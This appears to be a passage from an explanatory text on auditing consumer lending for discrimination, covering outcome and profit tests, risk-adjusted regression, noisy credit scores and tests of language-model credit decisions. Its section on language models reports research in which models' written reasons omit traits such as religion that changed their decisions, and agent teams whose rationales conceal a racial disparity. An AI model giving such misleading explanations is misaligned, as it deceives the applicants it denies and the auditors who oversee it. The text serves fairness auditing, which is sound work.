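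A positive result from this test is provably correct under one main assumption. The share of applicants who belong to group B must either rise steadily or fall steadily as the chance of repaying increases. This was roughly true in data from an online lending platform and in three other datasets. It can fail when the lender finds it much easier to tell good risks from bad in one group than in the other. In one example, a lender applies the same standard to two groups but approves 50% of one and 38% of the other, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67%. Because the second group is approved less often but repays more often, the test wrongly finds discrimination against it, when in fact its risks are just easier to tell apart. Since credit scores may be less informative about people with thin credit files, an auditor of loans should check the assumption before relying on the test.

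### A lender whose examiners differed

A better comparison would look only at marginal applicants, those the lender barely approved or barely denied. In the 10% example, they are the people with a 10% risk, and they default equally often in both groups. An auditor who could identify them would see that the lender used a single standard.

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) found them by using differences in leniency between loan examiners. It studied a British lender that made short-term loans of £200 to £2,000 at interest rates averaging about 600% a year. The lender's branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by a blind rotation, though immigrants generally saw an examiner of the same background. Examiners could approve or deny a loan but could not change its terms. The study covered 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners. An applicant who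 saw the most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than one who saw the strictest.

As in the two-examiner example, the extra approvals by lenient examiners show how marginal applicants turn out. Dobbie and colleagues measured profit instead of default, subtracting everything the lender advanced to a customer from everything the customer paid over time. The lender made £197 from marginal native-born applicants and £570 more than that from marginal immigrant applicants. It made £348 more from marginal older applicants than from marginal younger ones. Profits from marginal women and men did not differ significantly. The lender could therefore have made more money by approving more immigrants and older people.

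Comparing averages would have misled an auditor here. The average profit gap was only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older borrowers, and the averages falsely indicated a bias against women.

Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to the examiners' bonuses, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell if borrowers defaulted in the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later, when customers borrowed again. An immigrant with an unsteady income might miss an early payment but still be a profitable customer for years, so an examiner who wanted a bonus would turn her down.

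Early defaults among marginal applicants did not differ significantly between groups, but this is weak evidence on its own because the margins of error were more than 20 percentage points either way. Comparing stricter examiners with more lenient ones gives better evidence. The second most lenient fifth of examiners denied 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. The extra denials reduced the default rate by 2.3 percentage points but also reduced profit by £29 per applicant. With the same number of extra denials, a machine-learning model that predicted long-run profit could have raised profit by £38 per applicant. The examiners' bonuses encouraged them to avoid early defaults rather than find profitable customers, and they were evidently good at the first and bad at the second. A lending model trained to predict early default could also turn away profitable customers,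 even with no examiner involved.

The method requires that an examiner affect profit only by deciding who gets a loan, and that lenient examiners approve everyone stricter ones would. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign that either condition failed, though neither can be fully tested. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that even when both hold, the logical validity of a marginal outcome test depends on how closely the decision-maker's choices are tied to the outcome. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* gives a narrower, more defensible interpretation, in which a gap at the margin can show that the decision-maker did not rank people by an accurate prediction of the outcome it was supposed to pursue. The British results fit that interpretation well, since the examiners apparently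 pursued an outcome other than the lender's long-run profit.

The mortgage study by Elzayn and colleagues also tests marginal borrowers, defined as people whom one lender approved and another denied on a near-identical application. Marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal white borrowers, which a stricter standard for minorities would not produce. This is consistent with the finding that lenders had denied more of the Black applicants who repaid. Nine in ten applicants with a 10% risk of default will repay, so if more of a group's members are near the cut-off, lenders will deny more of its good borrowers under any standard.

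### Why profit is a better test of prices

A lender that charges everyone according to risk has no single cut-off for its prices, so an auditor needs something else to compare. Profit is a good candidate. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on every one-year loan and recovers nothing after a default. If the borrower's chance of default is p, the interest rate r must satisfy:

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.08

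A borrower with a 4% risk of default pays 12.5% interest, and one with a 10% risk pays 20%, so the lender expects to earn 8% from each. If one group contains a larger share of high-risk borrowers than another, the groups' default rates will differ but their expected returns will be the same. Comparing returns instead of default rates therefore avoids the problem of inframarginality.

If the lender mistakes the 10% risk for 8%, it charges 17.4% and earns only about 5.7%. A low return from a group therefore suggests its members paid too little for their risk, and a high return suggests they paid too much.

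This reasoning assumes that the lender wants the same expected return on every loan, however risky, and that competition prevents it from charging more to people who don't shop around. It also assumes that loans to each group cost about the same to make and service. If a lender wants a higher return on riskier loans, a riskier group will be more profitable even without discrimination.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

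Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to three-year loans made in 2019 by the automated US platform described at the start. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate r at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender advanced:

P₀ = Σₜ Cₜ / (1 + r)^(t/12)

P₀ is the total lent to a group, and Cₜ is what the group repaid in month t. Earlier payments count for more, and a default lowers the return because later payments never arrive.

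| Borrowers | Default rate | Average annual rate charged | Annual return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

The lender's returns suggest that Black borrowers got favourable prices relative to their risk. They paid higher rates than white borrowers, so an auditor who looked only at prices might have concluded that the lender overcharged them. But they defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers, who paid about the same rates, and the lender earned less from them than from any other racial group in the table. Men also got favourable prices relative to their risk, since they paid almost exactly what women paid but defaulted more often. Coots and colleagues looked for the reason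 for both patterns.

The platform does not appear to have deliberately sought lower returns from those groups. Its target return rose with risk, and Black borrowers and men had some of the highest average targets. Their loans also lost a larger share of principal, so risk aversion should have made those loans slightly more profitable.

The platform may also have misjudged borrowers' risk. Coots and colleagues tested their substitute model, which did not use race or sex, on loans left out of its training. Its predictions were accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. These two errors would produce the pattern in the returns.

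A substitute model may make mistakes that the original does not, so they also checked the lender's actual prices. Because the platform prices by risk, people paying the same rate should have had roughly the same score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The platform's own score therefore probably had the same errors. Other auditors could repeat this check without seeing a lender's model, because it needs only interest rates, defaults and each borrower's group.

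The last possible explanation was that men and Black applicants were choosier about offers. If they accepted only bargains, their loans would be less profitable even if the lender's offers were fair. Coots and colleagues estimated how a loan's return depends on its size, its interest rate and the borrower's risk, and used this to predict the returns if every approved applicant had taken the first offer. The predicted returns showed the same gaps.

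This check involves some guesswork, because only about 15% of approved applicants in the later data accepted an offer, and those who declined may have differed from those who accepted. But acceptance rates don't fit the shopping explanation well either. Men accepted offers less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), as that explanation would predict, but Black applicants accepted more often than white applicants (16.4% against 13.4%).

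The audit is good evidence that this platform's prices did not match risk equally well across groups. But it relies on inferred race and sex, so the true gaps may be larger, as Coots and colleagues suggest, or smaller. Like any comparison of prices, it also misses unfair denials.

The pandemic may also have affected the repayment records, because three-year loans made in 2019 were still running when it began. Elzayn and colleagues found that the gap in mortgage defaults between minority and white borrowers grew substantially in 2020. If personal loans followed the same pattern, part of the low return on loans to Black borrowers came from an event that no lender could have anticipated when setting rates in 2019. The measured gap would still be correct, but it would be a poorer guide to how the model performs in normal years. Evidence from mortgages suggests that the pandemic is not the whole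 explanation. Elzayn and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on mortgages made between 2004 and 2021, without using race, and it also underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

### Ignoring race or pricing risk equally

Such errors can arise even in a model that makes the best possible use of its data. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical files, and 100 of them are Black. 14% of the Black borrowers and 10% of the others will default. A model without data on race has to give everyone the same estimate, and the most accurate one is the overall rate of 10.4%. Because Black borrowers are the smaller group, the error is larger for them. The estimate is 3.6 points too low for Black borrowers and 0.4 points too high for the others.

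Coots and colleagues do not know why borrowers with similar files defaulted at different rates. One suggestion is that some people have family or friends who can help them through a bad month, which a credit file doesn't record. A lender might be able to use data on such help to correct the model without using race, but it is not clear what data would work or whether the lender could collect it.

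Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, so its predicted default rates matched the actual ones in every group. It hardly improved the model's ability to tell defaulters from repayers. Given one of each, the model rated the defaulter as riskier 66.7% of the time, up from 66.5%. Coots and colleagues estimated that if the platform used this model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would barely change for everyone else.

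US law forbids a lender to use protected traits to set prices, because that would be disparate treatment. Yet Coots and colleagues argue that a price gap unrelated to creditworthiness could itself be an unlawful disparate impact. On that view, the platform may be unable to both ignore protected traits and charge people with equal risk the same price. Ignoring these traits does not consistently favour or harm the groups the law was meant to protect, since ignoring sex makes women pay too much for their risk, while ignoring race makes Black borrowers pay too little for theirs.

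An auditor has more freedom to use race than the lender, because using it to check a model's predictions is different from using it to set someone's price. The auditor should apply the same check to the reference rule. A rule that ignores race and sex can have the same errors as the model, so the two may agree about a borrower's risk and both be wrong.

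## Does the comparison work when a language model decides?

The lending models described so far turn a fixed list of facts into a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a lender gives it an application and asks for a decision, it can return an approval or denial, an interest rate and a paragraph of reasons.

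An auditor can still compare a language model's decisions with a reference rule, but the disagreements are harder to interpret. The rule of 660 and 43% uses two numbers, but a language model can be influenced by anything in the file, including the applicant's name and the tone of her covering letter. Its answers also depend on the prompt, the lender's written instructions, so rewording a sentence may change who gets a loan. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get a different answer when it is run again, and a failed replay is no longer good evidence of a data error or a manual override. The reasons given for a decision are also generated text and may not describe what produced it.

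Lenders do not seem to rely on language models for credit decisions yet. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that language models are not standard as standalone credit-risk models and typically do worse than established methods on tabular data. They are better at reading documents, so a lender might use one to extract facts from text for a conventional model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models directly for mortgage underwriting either. The surveys they cite, in which 75% to 80% of firms use AI, cover AI of every kind. The fairness results below therefore come from prompts that researchers wrote for experiments, and none of them measures a lender's actual decisions.

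### Two kinds of comparison

An auditor can also test a language model without an outside rule, by giving it pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and comparing its decisions.

The two comparisons detect different problems. Suppose a model denies everyone whose income comes from gig work, and group B has more gig workers. Changing the names on applications doesn't change the model's decisions, so it passes the name test. Comparing its decisions with the rule's shows that it denies many people in group B whom the rule would approve.

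Now suppose another model denies 10% of rule-approved applicants in each group. Group B's applicants have more savings, and the model would have denied only 6% of them if their names had not counted against them. Comparison with the rule shows no gap between the groups, but the name test reveals that names raised group B's denial rate by 4 percentage points. If the model approves an application under one name and denies it under another, the test does not show which decision was right. The auditor still needs a rule or repayment records to determine that.

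Names are also an imperfect signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how people or models might read the names in its tests and found that the names conveyed social class as well as race. When a model treats two names differently, it could be responding to either.

A language model can also give different answers to the same application. If it approves a borderline application 90% of the time, whatever name is on it, two copies with different names will get different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Different answers to a single pair therefore do not prove that the name mattered. The auditor has to submit each version several times and check whether the answers differ more when the name changes than when the same version is repeated.

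An auditor can easily get that check wrong by comparing answers across six names with pairs of repeated runs. Even if names have no effect, the six answers will not all match in 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 47% of cases, while two repeated runs will differ in only 18%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that names had multiplied the disagreements by 2.6. Morla and colleagues prove that the same inflation affects scores. With normally distributed noise, the average spread across six names is 2.25 times the average difference between two runs. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

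One study collected 7,909 decisions from four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. It shuffled the name labels at random within each set of matched files, thousands of times, to see whether the real labels produced larger group differences than the shuffled ones. Names had consistent effects only in hiring, where the effects were small and white men's names scored lowest. Only two of the four models handled loan applications, so this is limited evidence about lending.

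An auditor can remove most of the randomness in a language model's answers by setting its "temperature" to zero. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) did this in a mortgage test that changed only the applicant's stated race. But if the lender uses a higher temperature, a test at zero captures only one of the answers a real applicant might get.

### The mortgage experiment

In an August 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues reported the best-known test of this kind, which they ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) gave more detail in conference slides with the same title.

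One study used 1,000 real mortgage applications from HMDA records and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). The prompt also gave the loan amount, the property's value, the applicant's income and debts, and the state. The model had to decide whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. Because each application appeared with both races at every credit score, any systematic difference between the answers for Black and white applicants had to come from race.

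The main results are for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and gave them interest rates 35 basis points higher. The gaps were larger among applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points.

Bowen and colleagues also express the gaps in credit-score points. Raising the score by one standard deviation, about 61 points in this design, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. A Black applicant would therefore have needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. The figure is so large partly because the model approved most applications whatever the score. Interest rates depended much more on the score, so the gap in rates was equivalent to only about 30 points. For the models as a group, the 2025 paper reports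 about 52 points for approvals and 22 for rates.

Lenders would not normally give a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with race removed and a name or city added. They used names that at least 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white, and the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state.

| What the prompt contained (GPT-4 Turbo) | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
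|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race, with an instruction to use no bias | about 0 | 14 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 10 |
| City only | 0.3 (not significant) | 6 |

The results for names and cities are more relevant to lending and much smaller. A lender could remove names before giving the file to the model, though removing every clue from free text would be harder.

The instruction in the second row was one sentence, "You should use no bias in making this decision", placed before each question. It eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap by 60%. This is encouraging, but the experiment used GPT-4 Turbo with race stated outright, so it does not show that the instruction would remove the effect of a name, or of a clue that neither the lender nor the auditor had noticed.

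Bowen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders, using another 1,000 loans from 2022 with the borrowers' actual credit scores. When they withheld race, the model's rates correlated strongly with the lenders' prices. After adjustment for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, neither the lenders nor the model charged Black borrowers significantly more. When they disclosed race, the model charged Black borrowers 43 basis points more after the same adjustment.

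The interest rates the model set with race withheld also predicted which borrowers would fall behind on their payments. But they added no significant information beyond the credit score, so much of the model's apparent skill came from the score it was given in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in missed payments between Black and white borrowers, and argue that charging Black borrowers higher interest rates was therefore unlikely to maximise profit. That evidence is weak, because Black borrowers' rate of missed payments could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower than white borrowers' to 9 points higher, within the margin of error.

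An overall rate of agreement with lenders would not have exposed the problem. An earlier version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model's approvals matched real lenders' decisions for 92.3% of applications. It also reported the gap equivalent to 120 points of credit score.

### Even decisions with uneven processing

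Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England found no such gap in a newer model. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name, and gave them to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that anyone can download. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 favouring the Black name.

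Matching reduces the margin of error to about 0.6 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for two unmatched groups of 1,500. The test therefore rules out an approval gap as large as the 1.3 points that GPT-4 Turbo showed for names, at least for this model and prompt.

Because Gemma is open, Tripathy and Buckmann could also examine how it processed the applications. The model passes text through 48 layers, each producing a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state for the white name from the one for the Black name, and averaged the differences across all pairs. The average difference grew steadily from layer to layer but almost disappeared in the last one.

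To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the hidden state for individual applications:

new hidden state = original hidden state + α × average difference

The test used 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. With α at 40, adding the difference in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Inserting the larger difference from a late layer into a middle one reversed all 32 with an α of only 10. But subtracting the difference from denied applications with Black names produced few approvals. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that the result reflects race and not just any change of name.

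This shows that the model contains information about race that can change its decisions when amplified. It doesn't show that race changed any decision in the original test, because that information isn't multiplied by 10 or 40 in real applications. The result also varies between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also gave even outcomes, but the intervention worked best on applications with Black names in Qwen, while intervening in Llama's hidden states made its answers incoherent.

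Even the outcomes an auditor measures may not last. Tripathy and Buckmann found that rewording the instructions without mentioning race, or training the same model slightly more, could create a racial gap in its outcomes. An auditor who can test only outputs should therefore repeat the test whenever the lender changes the prompt or the model, rather than rely on a general certificate for "Gemma-3-12B".

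### Reasons that omit an influence

An auditor who reads a model's stated reasons can miss improper influences on its decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show why in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave 2,500 synthetic loan applications to seven models and asked for a decision with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers used another language model to suggest traits that might affect decisions and to write two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite. They flagged a trait if it significantly changed the approval rate and the deciding model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

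The flagged traits changed loan approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6 points and members of minority religions by 3.7.

Two versions of one application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 denied one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the denial, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while in its reasoning for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion appeared in neither explanation. An auditor who read only one of them would have seen an ordinary credit decision. A lender that copied such reasons into its adverse action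 notices could mislead the people it denied.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and leave others to judge whether an effect is unfair. Better English, for example, might help someone deal with a lender, but it is also closely related to national origin, a protected trait. Their method can miss influences because it tests only the traits the other model suggests and drops those openly cited in the reasoning. Since a language model wrote the altered applications, some may differ in more than the intended trait, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed traits.

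These effects run in the opposite direction to those in the mortgage experiment, in which Black applicants did worse. The studies used different models, prompts and applications, and Arcuschin and colleagues asked for reasoning before the decision. An auditor should not assume that a language model will disadvantage the groups that lenders have historically disadvantaged, or that newer models have reversed the pattern, and can only find out by testing the lender's own system.

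### Several models deciding together

Developers can also divide a decision among several "agents", usually copies of one language model with different instructions. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers hiring, but also reports 24,000 credit decisions simulated with versions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen. The same model played a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower's advocate, who assessed each application before a second stage of underwriting review.

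The researchers kept each applicant's income and requested loan the same while changing other details. Applicants from a low-ranked university were approved 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those from a top one, and they received slightly lower scores before the final decision. A past layoff lowered approval by 0.6 to 7.9 points, and the agents asked for further investigation up to 14.3 points more often. Minority applicants were approved more often in some comparisons and less often in others, and the agents asked for further investigation up to 3.2 points more often.

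Comparing final decisions with a reference rule would miss the extra investigations. At a real lender, these could mean more paperwork and delay, even for people who eventually got the loan, but nobody carried them out in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues also report the differences without significance tests, so some of the smallest could easily be noise. A layoff may be a legitimate reason to check someone's income, so the figures show where an auditor should look but do not establish discrimination.

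*AgentFairBench* cites another simulation of credit scoring, by Madigan and colleagues, in which a group of agents showed a bias that no single agent accounted for. The auditor therefore has to test the whole system as well as its parts.

Discussion among agents can also hide a disparity. In *Disparity Laundering* (2026), a study of simulated medical triage, teams of agents assessed Black and white versions of the same patient. The final decision differed in 62 of 720 paired runs, yet none of the 1,983 written rationales behind those differences mentioned race. In one case, three of five agents initially rated the Black version as more urgent than the white one. The other two then changed their answers, and every later stage was unanimous. Each record looked reasonable by itself, and only a comparison of the two versions exposed the difference. A credit auditor who sampled individual files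 would face the same difficulty.

### When the rule needs interpretation

So far the language model has been the system under audit, but it can also help apply the reference when the reference is a lender's written policy that someone has to interpret. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to check loans to companies against the bank's lending policy.

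The prototype works in two steps. First, the model reads the policy's 90 paragraphs and extracts the requirements that a loan application must meet. Then it checks each application against each requirement and explains its verdict. Because the steps are separate, an expert can correct the list of requirements before the model applies it.

Voboril ran the extraction five times. It produced 37 different rules in all, 33 of which appeared in every run. All 16 rules that an expert considered critical were among them. This suggests that randomness had little effect on the results, but a model can misread a paragraph the same way five times, so the expert's review is still necessary.

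For the second step, Voboril had the model check 11 real applications against 36 rules, which made 396 checks. The model marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions (departures that the bank may allow but must document) and 38 as non-compliant. It could not decide 25 because information was missing, and it referred the other two to a person.

Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in those applications, and the model flagged 11. The two misses show that a written rule can leave room for interpretation. In one, the model recognised the exception but marked the application as compliant because the application had already disclosed it. That was an error if "compliant" means that no exception exists, but not if it means that the bank has documented the exception properly. In the other, the application listed conditions attached to an earlier loan, and the model could not determine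 whether they also applied to the new one. Of the two checks that the model referred to a person, one involved unclear requirements for capital and cash flow.

The model also found some exceptions and omissions that staff had overlooked. But it tended to flag too much, and Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings in detail, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Voboril presents the prototype as support for reviewers, not a replacement. The study did not test fairness, and its results for corporate loans may not apply to consumer lending.

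An auditor who used a language model as the reference would have to check the model before blaming the lender for a disagreement. For example, an applicant's debt-to-income ratio might be 41% if her overtime counts as income and 46% if it doesn't. If the policy requires only that income be "stable", the model might count overtime for one applicant and ignore it for another. The auditor could test for this by giving the model the same file under different names. If its answers changed with the name, the reference would contain the same kind of disparity it was supposed to measure. Even if they didn't, someone would still have to decide whether overtime counts as stable income and write that decision into the rule.

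## What if the reference rule is itself disputed?

The lender or its critics may reject a reference rule even if the auditor has written it down clearly. They may object that the rule predicts repayment badly, that it does so less well for one group than for another, or that its inputs are an unjust basis for credit even if they predict repayment well.

An auditor can use repayment records to test a rule's accuracy, overall and within each group, although those records are missing for the people lenders denied. Repayment data cannot show whether the rule's inputs are just. If people who grew up poor miss more payments, the records can confirm it and other research may explain it, but whether a lender may hold their background against them is a moral question. Many complaints mix concerns about accuracy and justice. Someone who calls credit scores unfair may mean that they are inaccurate for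 people with thin files, or that they penalize people for their parents' poverty. More accurate scores would address only the first complaint.

### A different rule, the opposite verdict

The invented lender approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The original reference rule approved 66.7% and 50%, a gap of 16.7 points, so the model appeared to widen the gap by 13.3 points. Suppose the lender proposes an alternative rule that gives more weight to a long credit history. It approves 440 of the 600 people in group A (73.3%) and 160 of the 400 in group B (40%), a gap of 33.3 points. Compared with this rule, the same model narrows the gap by 3.3 points.

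Both calculations are correct, and both use the same lending decisions. The auditor cannot say whether the model widens or narrows the gap without naming the reference rule.

The model's own gap of 30 points and its adverse impact ratio of 0.57 don't depend on which reference rule is better. The auditor can also point out that the model approves 160 people in group B, as many as the alternative rule does, and narrows the gap only by approving 20 fewer people in group A than the alternative rule does.

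The auditor can learn more by running every application through both rules. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Group A applicants | Denied by the model | Group B applicants | Denied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules approve | 380 | 38 | 140 | 28 |
| Only the original rule approves | 20 | 2 | 60 | 22 |
| Only the alternative rule approves | 60 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Neither rule approves | 140 | 130 | 180 | 178 |
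| All | 600 | 180 | 400 | 240 |

Among people whom both rules approve, the model denies 10% of group A and 20% of group B. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would turn up about once in 400 samples. The result is similar under the alternative rule alone, where the model denies 48 of the 440 people the rule approves in group A (11%) and 40 of the 160 in group B (25%). The lender's preferred rule therefore makes the total gap look better, but the model still denies qualified applicants more often in group B than in group A. This doesn't show in the totals because the model also approves 40 people in group B whom the alternative rule would deny, which offsets the 40 denials.

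Other counts in the table could have produced the same totals and a different finding, so comparing the rules' approval rates is not enough.

### Adjusting for too much

If an auditor tries to avoid choosing between rules by adjusting for everything the lender recorded, they risk included-variable bias, because some of those facts may not justify a denial.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* with a simplified version of Griggs v. Duke Power, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. In their version, the company promotes only people with diplomas, and among them the chance of promotion rises with experience. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and experience is the same in both groups. The company then promotes 35% of white employees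 and 15% of Black employees. An analyst who compares people with the same experience and diploma status will find no racial gap. That is correct for disparate treatment, but it misses the effect of the diploma requirement, which had little to do with job performance.

The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a lender's model penalises applicants with prepaid phones, although they default no more often than other people with similar finances. In group B, 60% of applicants have prepaid phones, compared with 20% in group A. The lender denies 10% of low-risk applicants and 40% of high-risk applicants if they don't have a prepaid phone, and having one raises either rate by 20 percentage points. In group A, 80% of applicants are low-risk, compared with 50% in group B.

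| Applicants compared | Denied in group A | Denied in group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 37% | 17 |
| Low risk (5% chance of default) | 14% | 22% | 8 |
| High risk (15% chance of default) | 44% | 52% | 8 |
| Same risk and same type of phone | the same | the same | 0 |

The raw gap of 17 points overstates the problem, because 9 points reflect differences in risk. Adjusting for phones as well removes the other 8 points, even though default risk does not justify those 8 points.

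Risk-adjusted regression, which *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) introduced, is designed to find those 8 points. The auditor begins by estimating each applicant's risk from all the recorded facts. Prepaid phones don't predict default, so they have no effect on the estimate. The auditor then adjusts for estimated risk alone:

log-odds of denial = θ(group) + g(risk)

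Here g is a curve that lets denials rise with risk, and the difference between the groups' values of θ is the disparity that risk does not explain. Finally, the auditor works out how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion.

In the example, suppose the lender knew something the file omits, and 27% of group B's apparently low-risk applicants were really high-risk. Applying group A's denial rates to this mix would give 0.73 × 14% + 0.27 × 44%, or about 22%, which matches the actual denial rate for these applicants. The disparity among apparently low-risk applicants would disappear, but only if the average risk of those in group B were 7.7% instead of 5%. The auditor can check part of this against borrowers' repayment because, as Jung and colleagues note, the outcomes of people who received a given decision rule out some of the possible errors.

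The method's main test used 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011 to examine whether officers frisked people based on the chance of finding a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped and 57% of the Black pedestrians, whose odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high. Adjusting for every recorded fact reduced the ratio to about 1.2. Those facts included "furtive movements", which were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting instead for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon raised the ratio to about 2, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. A disparity remained even after the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon.

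These figures show that the usual adjustment can hide a large disparity, but they don't measure how large the effect is in lending. A single figure can also mislead. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians when risk was low, but less often when it was high. An auditor of loans should therefore report the gap at several levels of risk.

The auditor also has to decide whether the risk estimate may use race. Coots and colleagues found that a model without it underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and such an estimate would make a lender that judged risk accurately look too harsh on them. More fundamentally, the method assumes that predicted risk is the right standard. It can justify removing prepaid phones from a disputed rule if they don't help predict default, but it cannot resolve an objection to an input that does.

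### Noisier scores

People who accept risk as the standard may still object that a rule measures risk less accurately for one group. To test whether credit scores have this problem, Blattner and Nelson linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to marketing and property records. They estimated income and inferred minority status from names and addresses.

For applicants who were denied a mortgage, the researchers looked at other debts. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. Default on these debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but the two were closely related among people who got a mortgage.

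The score ranked defaulters and repayers 7% to 9% less accurately in the disadvantaged groups. It also explained 18% less of the variation in default among minority applicants than among others, and 16% less among the poorest quarter of applicants than among the rest.

A noisy score can hurt good applicants even if it is right on average. Suppose true creditworthiness, measured on the scale of the score, averages 640 in both groups with a standard deviation of 50. A score equals true creditworthiness plus random noise, and the lender's best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

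estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = 50² / (50² + noise²)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 in group A and 55 in group B, w is 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B. Two applicants with a score of 680 have estimates of 672 in group A and 658 in group B. A lender that requires 660 will approve the first and deny the second, although the groups are equally creditworthy on average. Noise can also help applicants. At a score of 600, the estimates are 608 in group A and 622 in group B, so a lender that requires 620 would approve only the applicant from group B.

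The noise in this example is 2.2 times as large in group B, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimated between minority and other mortgage applicants. In their model of the market, which also assumes bell-shaped distributions, making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals of minority applicants would come from fewer denials of people whose true risk was low enough to justify a loan.

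Most of this noise comes from the credit files, so better formulas would not remove it. Giving minority applicants extra weight when fitting a model made little difference. About half of the gap in accuracy reflected features of the files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults. Recording rent payments might add missing history to some files.

Better data would also leave about half of the approval gap in place, because the simulation did not change each group's actual default risk. It is less certain that the other half would close, since Bakker and colleagues conclude that average scores would differ even more by race if they captured group differences in delinquency accurately. The two findings are compatible, because a score can be both noisy for individuals and too generous to a group on average. But an auditor should not assume that a better score would narrow every gap.

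Assessing the alternative rule depends on why a long credit history counts in an applicant's favour. A short file may mean that the applicant is riskier, or only that the estimate of their risk is less certain. The auditor can test this by comparing default rates, and the rule's accuracy, between people with long and short files in each group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue in *Differential validity in fair lending* that regulators should explicitly recognise such differences in accuracy, which traditional enforcement neglects.

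### Two kinds of equality that conflict

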